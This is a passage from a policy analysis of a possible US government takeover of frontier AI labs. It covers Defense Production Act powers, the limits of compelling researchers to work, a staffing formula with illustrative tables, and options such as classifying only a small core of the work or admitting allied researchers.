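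Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) called for outright public ownership, arguing that oligarchs should not control a weapon of mass destruction. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) took the opposite position, noting that every major technological revolution leads to calls for political control.

What the administration has actually done is much milder:

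- In July, federal agencies committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department effort to speed up science with AI, according to Stan (2026), in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*. The money covers 278 projects, or about $18 million each on average, so this is a research programme and leaves the labs alone.
- In October, Trump named four officials to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", which is supposed to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and other groups. It has no budget or statutory authority, as Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, reported. One of the four is Emil Michael, who had listed Anthropic's foreign workforce among the Pentagon's concerns.

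The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, held a forecasting workshop on the government's role with six professional forecasters and five AI policy experts. The economist Sebastien Laye wrote in the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025) that the participants doubted the government could run a large project directly, because the talent is specialised and private companies already lead. Laye concluded that a new Manhattan Project was "not feasible". But the group was small and met in 2025, and Laye was arguing for his own alternative. A year later, Commerce cut off foreign access to two of Anthropic's models in one evening, which few people would have expected.

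Another, more general reason for doubt is that governments mostly buy the steel, electricity and computers their armies depend on from private firms, and keep only the final weapon secret. Gibbons (2026) similarly argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. The comparison with steel would be weaker if a single model could design weapons or break into networks by itself, because governments would then want to keep the model itself secret.

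A government takeover of every frontier lab therefore seems unlikely in the near future, though a crisis could quickly change that. Partial control has already happened once.

### What the law can make people do

The government can bar people from frontier work much more easily than it can make them do it.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act if Anthropic didn't accept the Pentagon's terms by that Friday, according to people cited in Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026). The Act is a Korean War law that lets the President direct private industry for national defence. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, explains its two main powers over companies:

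- Under the priority power, the government can move its orders to the front of the queue and require a capable company to accept them. Agencies use this regularly.
- Under the allocation power, it can control how companies distribute materials, services and facilities. Presidents have barely used this since the Korean War, when the government rationed metals such as copper and aluminium.

It is unclear whether either power can force a company to make something new. If the Pentagon only wanted Anthropic to drop the restrictions in its contract, the government could argue that the model was still the same product. Retraining the model to remove its safeguards looks much more like ordering a new one. It would also require researchers, whereas changing the contract would require only lawyers.

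The Act gives the government no clear power to make those researchers work. *Priority in contracts and orders*, in the U.S. Code, excludes "contracts of employment" from the priority power, an exclusion that dates from the original 1950 Act. The allocation power has no such exclusion, so a government lawyer could argue that "services" include a researcher's labour. That argument seems strained, and the Thirteenth Amendment's ban on involuntary servitude would be an obstacle. If the government had ordered Anthropic to retrain its model and the engineers had resigned, the government could have prosecuted the company but could not have forced the engineers to return.

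Hegseth's threat never reached a court. Lawfare reported that by that Friday the administration had apparently dropped it and chosen to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Phillips (2026) writes in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* that nobody has tested the Act on frontier models, and that it is due to expire in December 2026 unless Congress extends it.

The government could also buy a lab. The Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act of 1950* explains that Title III of the Act already allows loans, loan guarantees and direct purchases, but these are meant to expand the supply of critical goods. Buying a whole frontier lab would presumably need a large appropriation from Congress. Seizing one would probably also need a new law. When President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike, the Supreme Court ruled that he had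 no authority to do so. The Constitution also requires the government to pay for what it takes. Whether it bought or seized the lab, the government would get the computers, code and weights, but the staff could resign immediately.

The government can still use contract terms. It can pay a company on condition that staff hold clearances, work at a particular site and accept monitoring. It can also make leaving expensive, for instance by paying bonuses only to people who stay for several years. Someone who resigned from a classified project would still have to keep its secrets, which would limit what they could do for a new employer. Aschenbrenner's "reduced freedom to leave" would probably have to come from terms like these. A military draft could compel people directly, but Congress would have to pass a law to restart it.

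### Estimating who would remain

A simple formula combines the people a takeover would exclude with the people who would quit:

Staff available = N × [c × k + (1 − c) × v] × (1 − q)

- N is the number of researchers before the takeover.
- c is the share who are US citizens.
- k is the share of citizens who have received clearances so far.
- v is the share of non-citizens who have been given exceptions.
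- q is the share of eligible people who quit.

Suppose, for illustration, that a lab has 1,000 researchers and 60 percent are citizens. Half of the citizens have clearances, 5 percent of the non-citizens have exceptions, and a tenth of those eligible quit. The lab then has 1,000 × (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.05) × 0.9 = 288 researchers for the classified work. If 95 percent of the citizens have clearances, it has 531. The hypothetical lab in earlier sections had 650 citizens, which would raise the results to about 310 and 570.

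The 1,000 researchers divide up as follows:

| | Half of citizens cleared | 95% of citizens cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Non-citizens without an exception | 380 | 380 |
| Citizens without a clearance | 300 | 30 |
| Eligible people who quit | 32 | 59 |
| Available | 288 | 531 |

On these assumptions, the lab loses far more people to exclusion than to resignation. But most of the 300 citizens in the first column are only waiting for a clearance decision, which takes about eight months on average for Top Secret, and they can do other work in the meantime.

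An export-control rule would leave the lab with many more staff. If green-card holders are another 20 percent of the staff and the government grants no licences to other non-citizens, the lab keeps 800 eligible people, or 720 after a tenth quit, and doesn't have to wait for clearances. The export rule would leave fewer people than the 531 under the clearance rule only if more than a third of the 800 quit. To keep 720 people under the clearance rule, the lab would need the government to make exceptions for about 230 of the 400 non-citizens, and exceptions are meant to be rare.

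The next table varies one input at a time under the clearance rule and keeps the others as above:

| Input | Range | Available, half of citizens cleared | Available, 95% cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizen share (c) | 40% to 80% | 207 to 369 | 369 to 693 |
| Exceptions for non-citizens (v) | 0 to 50% | 270 to 450 | 513 to 693 |
| Share who quit (q) | 1% to 50% | 317 to 160 | 584 to 295 |

The share of citizens with clearances (k) matters most at first. Raising it from zero to 98 percent increases the number available from 18 to 547. The 18 are non-citizens with exceptions, but investigators have to check them too, so the true number on the first day would probably be close to zero.

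Once most citizens have their clearances, the citizen share has the largest effect on how many researchers remain. Each extra percentage point of citizens then adds about eight researchers, while each extra point of resignations removes about six and each extra point of exceptions adds about four. The government can't do much about the citizen share in the short run, because naturalisation takes years. It has much more control over exceptions, and its pay and the systems it asks people to build give it some influence over how many quit.

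The formula treats the inputs as independent, but they probably aren't. An American whose team has lost half its members may quit too, and citizens who spend eight months waiting may take other jobs. If the quit rate rose to 30 percent for these reasons, 413 people would remain instead of 531.

### What a headcount misses

The 531 might not include the people the lab most needs. If ten people at the hypothetical lab were as hard to replace as the few Alex Turner had in mind at Google, and were as likely to remain as everyone else, about five would remain on average. The government could keep more of them by considering them first for clearances and exceptions, but only if it knew who they were.

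Where those people went would matter too. Laye notes that nearly all leading research teams trace their origins to Google DeepMind and OpenAI, so a few people have repeatedly started new competitors. Harris and Harris report that researchers at the labs believe some individual insights could each let a rival train frontier models ten times more efficiently, and that an expert could explain such an insight in ten minutes. On that view, an excluded researcher could cause more harm by joining a Chinese lab than the loss of her work would.

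A clearance rule also breaks up teams. If each researcher has a 53 percent chance of remaining, independently of the others, about 4 percent of five-person teams would keep all their members, compared with about 19 percent under the export rule. Someone with a clearance is not allowed to explain classified results to a colleague who lacks one, so even people who remain in the same building may have to stop working together.

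Lower pay could push more people out. Anthropic spent nearly $600,000 per employee on personnel in the first half of 2026, presumably including shares, while ordinary federal salaries stop at around $200,000 a year. Researchers who became civil servants would take a very large pay cut, so the quit rate could be far above a tenth. But the government would not have to hire them directly. Contractors run most of the Energy Department's laboratories, and under Aschenbrenner's Boeing-style arrangement the companies could keep paying their own staff. Matching private pay for 1,000 researchers would cost roughly $1.2 billion a year, which is small compared with the "trillions" that Aschenbrenner expects Congress to spend on chips and power.

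All these losses could matter less if AI can do research. Aschenbrenner expects AI to have taken over most lab employees' work by the time superintelligence arrives. Hendrycks and colleagues describe 10,000 copies of an AI, each doing world-class research at 100 times human speed. Losing 400 ordinary researchers would have little effect on a lab with such a system.

But automation also makes delays more harmful. If AI made research ten times faster, a project that stopped for eight months while its staff waited for clearances would lose as much progress as it used to make in nearly seven years. The people who still directed and checked the AI's work would also be much harder to replace. Until automation is nearly complete, it may therefore make losing one of them more damaging.

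It would also weaken the staff's ability to refuse. Harris and Harris worry that a lab's most advanced work could end up controlled by one or a few people. A threat by 700 employees to resign would have little effect if the project needed only ten of them.

### Ways to lose fewer people

The most promising design is to classify only a small part of the work. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 jobs need a clearance. When half the citizens have clearances, the lab has 288 eligible people who are willing to stay, almost enough to fill those jobs. Another 612 can continue doing unclassified work, so the lab keeps 900 people. If 600 jobs needed a clearance instead, 312 of them would be empty, while 612 people would compete for 400 unclassified jobs.

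Whether the core can be that small depends on which secrets need protecting. Sella Nevo would apply the strictest rules only to the small groups who work directly with the weights, though he acknowledged to AI Frontiers that most staff would dislike working under such rules. But if Harris and Harris are right that a training insight can be as valuable as the weights, the core has to include everyone who knows those insights, which could be most of the research staff. A lab could divide the insights among teams, but that would slow research.

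Starting clearances before a takeover would reduce the early shortage. If the government began about eight months ahead, the hypothetical lab could have about 531 people ready on the first day instead of almost none. Officials would first have to find a way around the rule against clearing staff in advance. They would also have to investigate many people who might never need a clearance, and some researchers might take the requests as a sign that a takeover was coming and leave.

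Admitting allies would bring back some of the foreign staff. If 25 percent of the non-citizens got exceptions instead of 5 percent, 603 people would remain once most citizens had clearances, an increase of 72. The government could admit them under the existing authorizations if the work stayed at Secret or below, or it could negotiate a pact like the one Aschenbrenner proposes. A pact could also cover DeepMind's researchers in London. The United States would then depend partly on its allies' vetting, which failed badly with Klaus Fuchs.

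Stronger checks on what staff do could reduce the need to exclude foreign nationals. Anne Neuberger became the National Security Agency's chief risk officer after Edward Snowden leaked its documents in 2013. She told AI Frontiers that the agency began to treat every trusted insider as a possible threat. It now requires two authorised people to approve decisions about sensitive data. A lab could apply the same rule to anyone who asks to copy model weights, whatever their nationality.

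The government could also leave the labs in charge. Laye models this option on Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that funded and coordinated private companies' work on Covid vaccines. Officials would set goals and tests, coordinate computing power and help with security. Researchers would stay with their employers, and only those who handled government secrets would need clearances.

Chinese nationals would gain little from early clearances or a pact with allies, because even those with green cards are ineligible for a clearance and China would not be in the pact. They could keep doing frontier research only if much of it stayed unclassified or the government accepted a risk that clearance law is meant to prevent.
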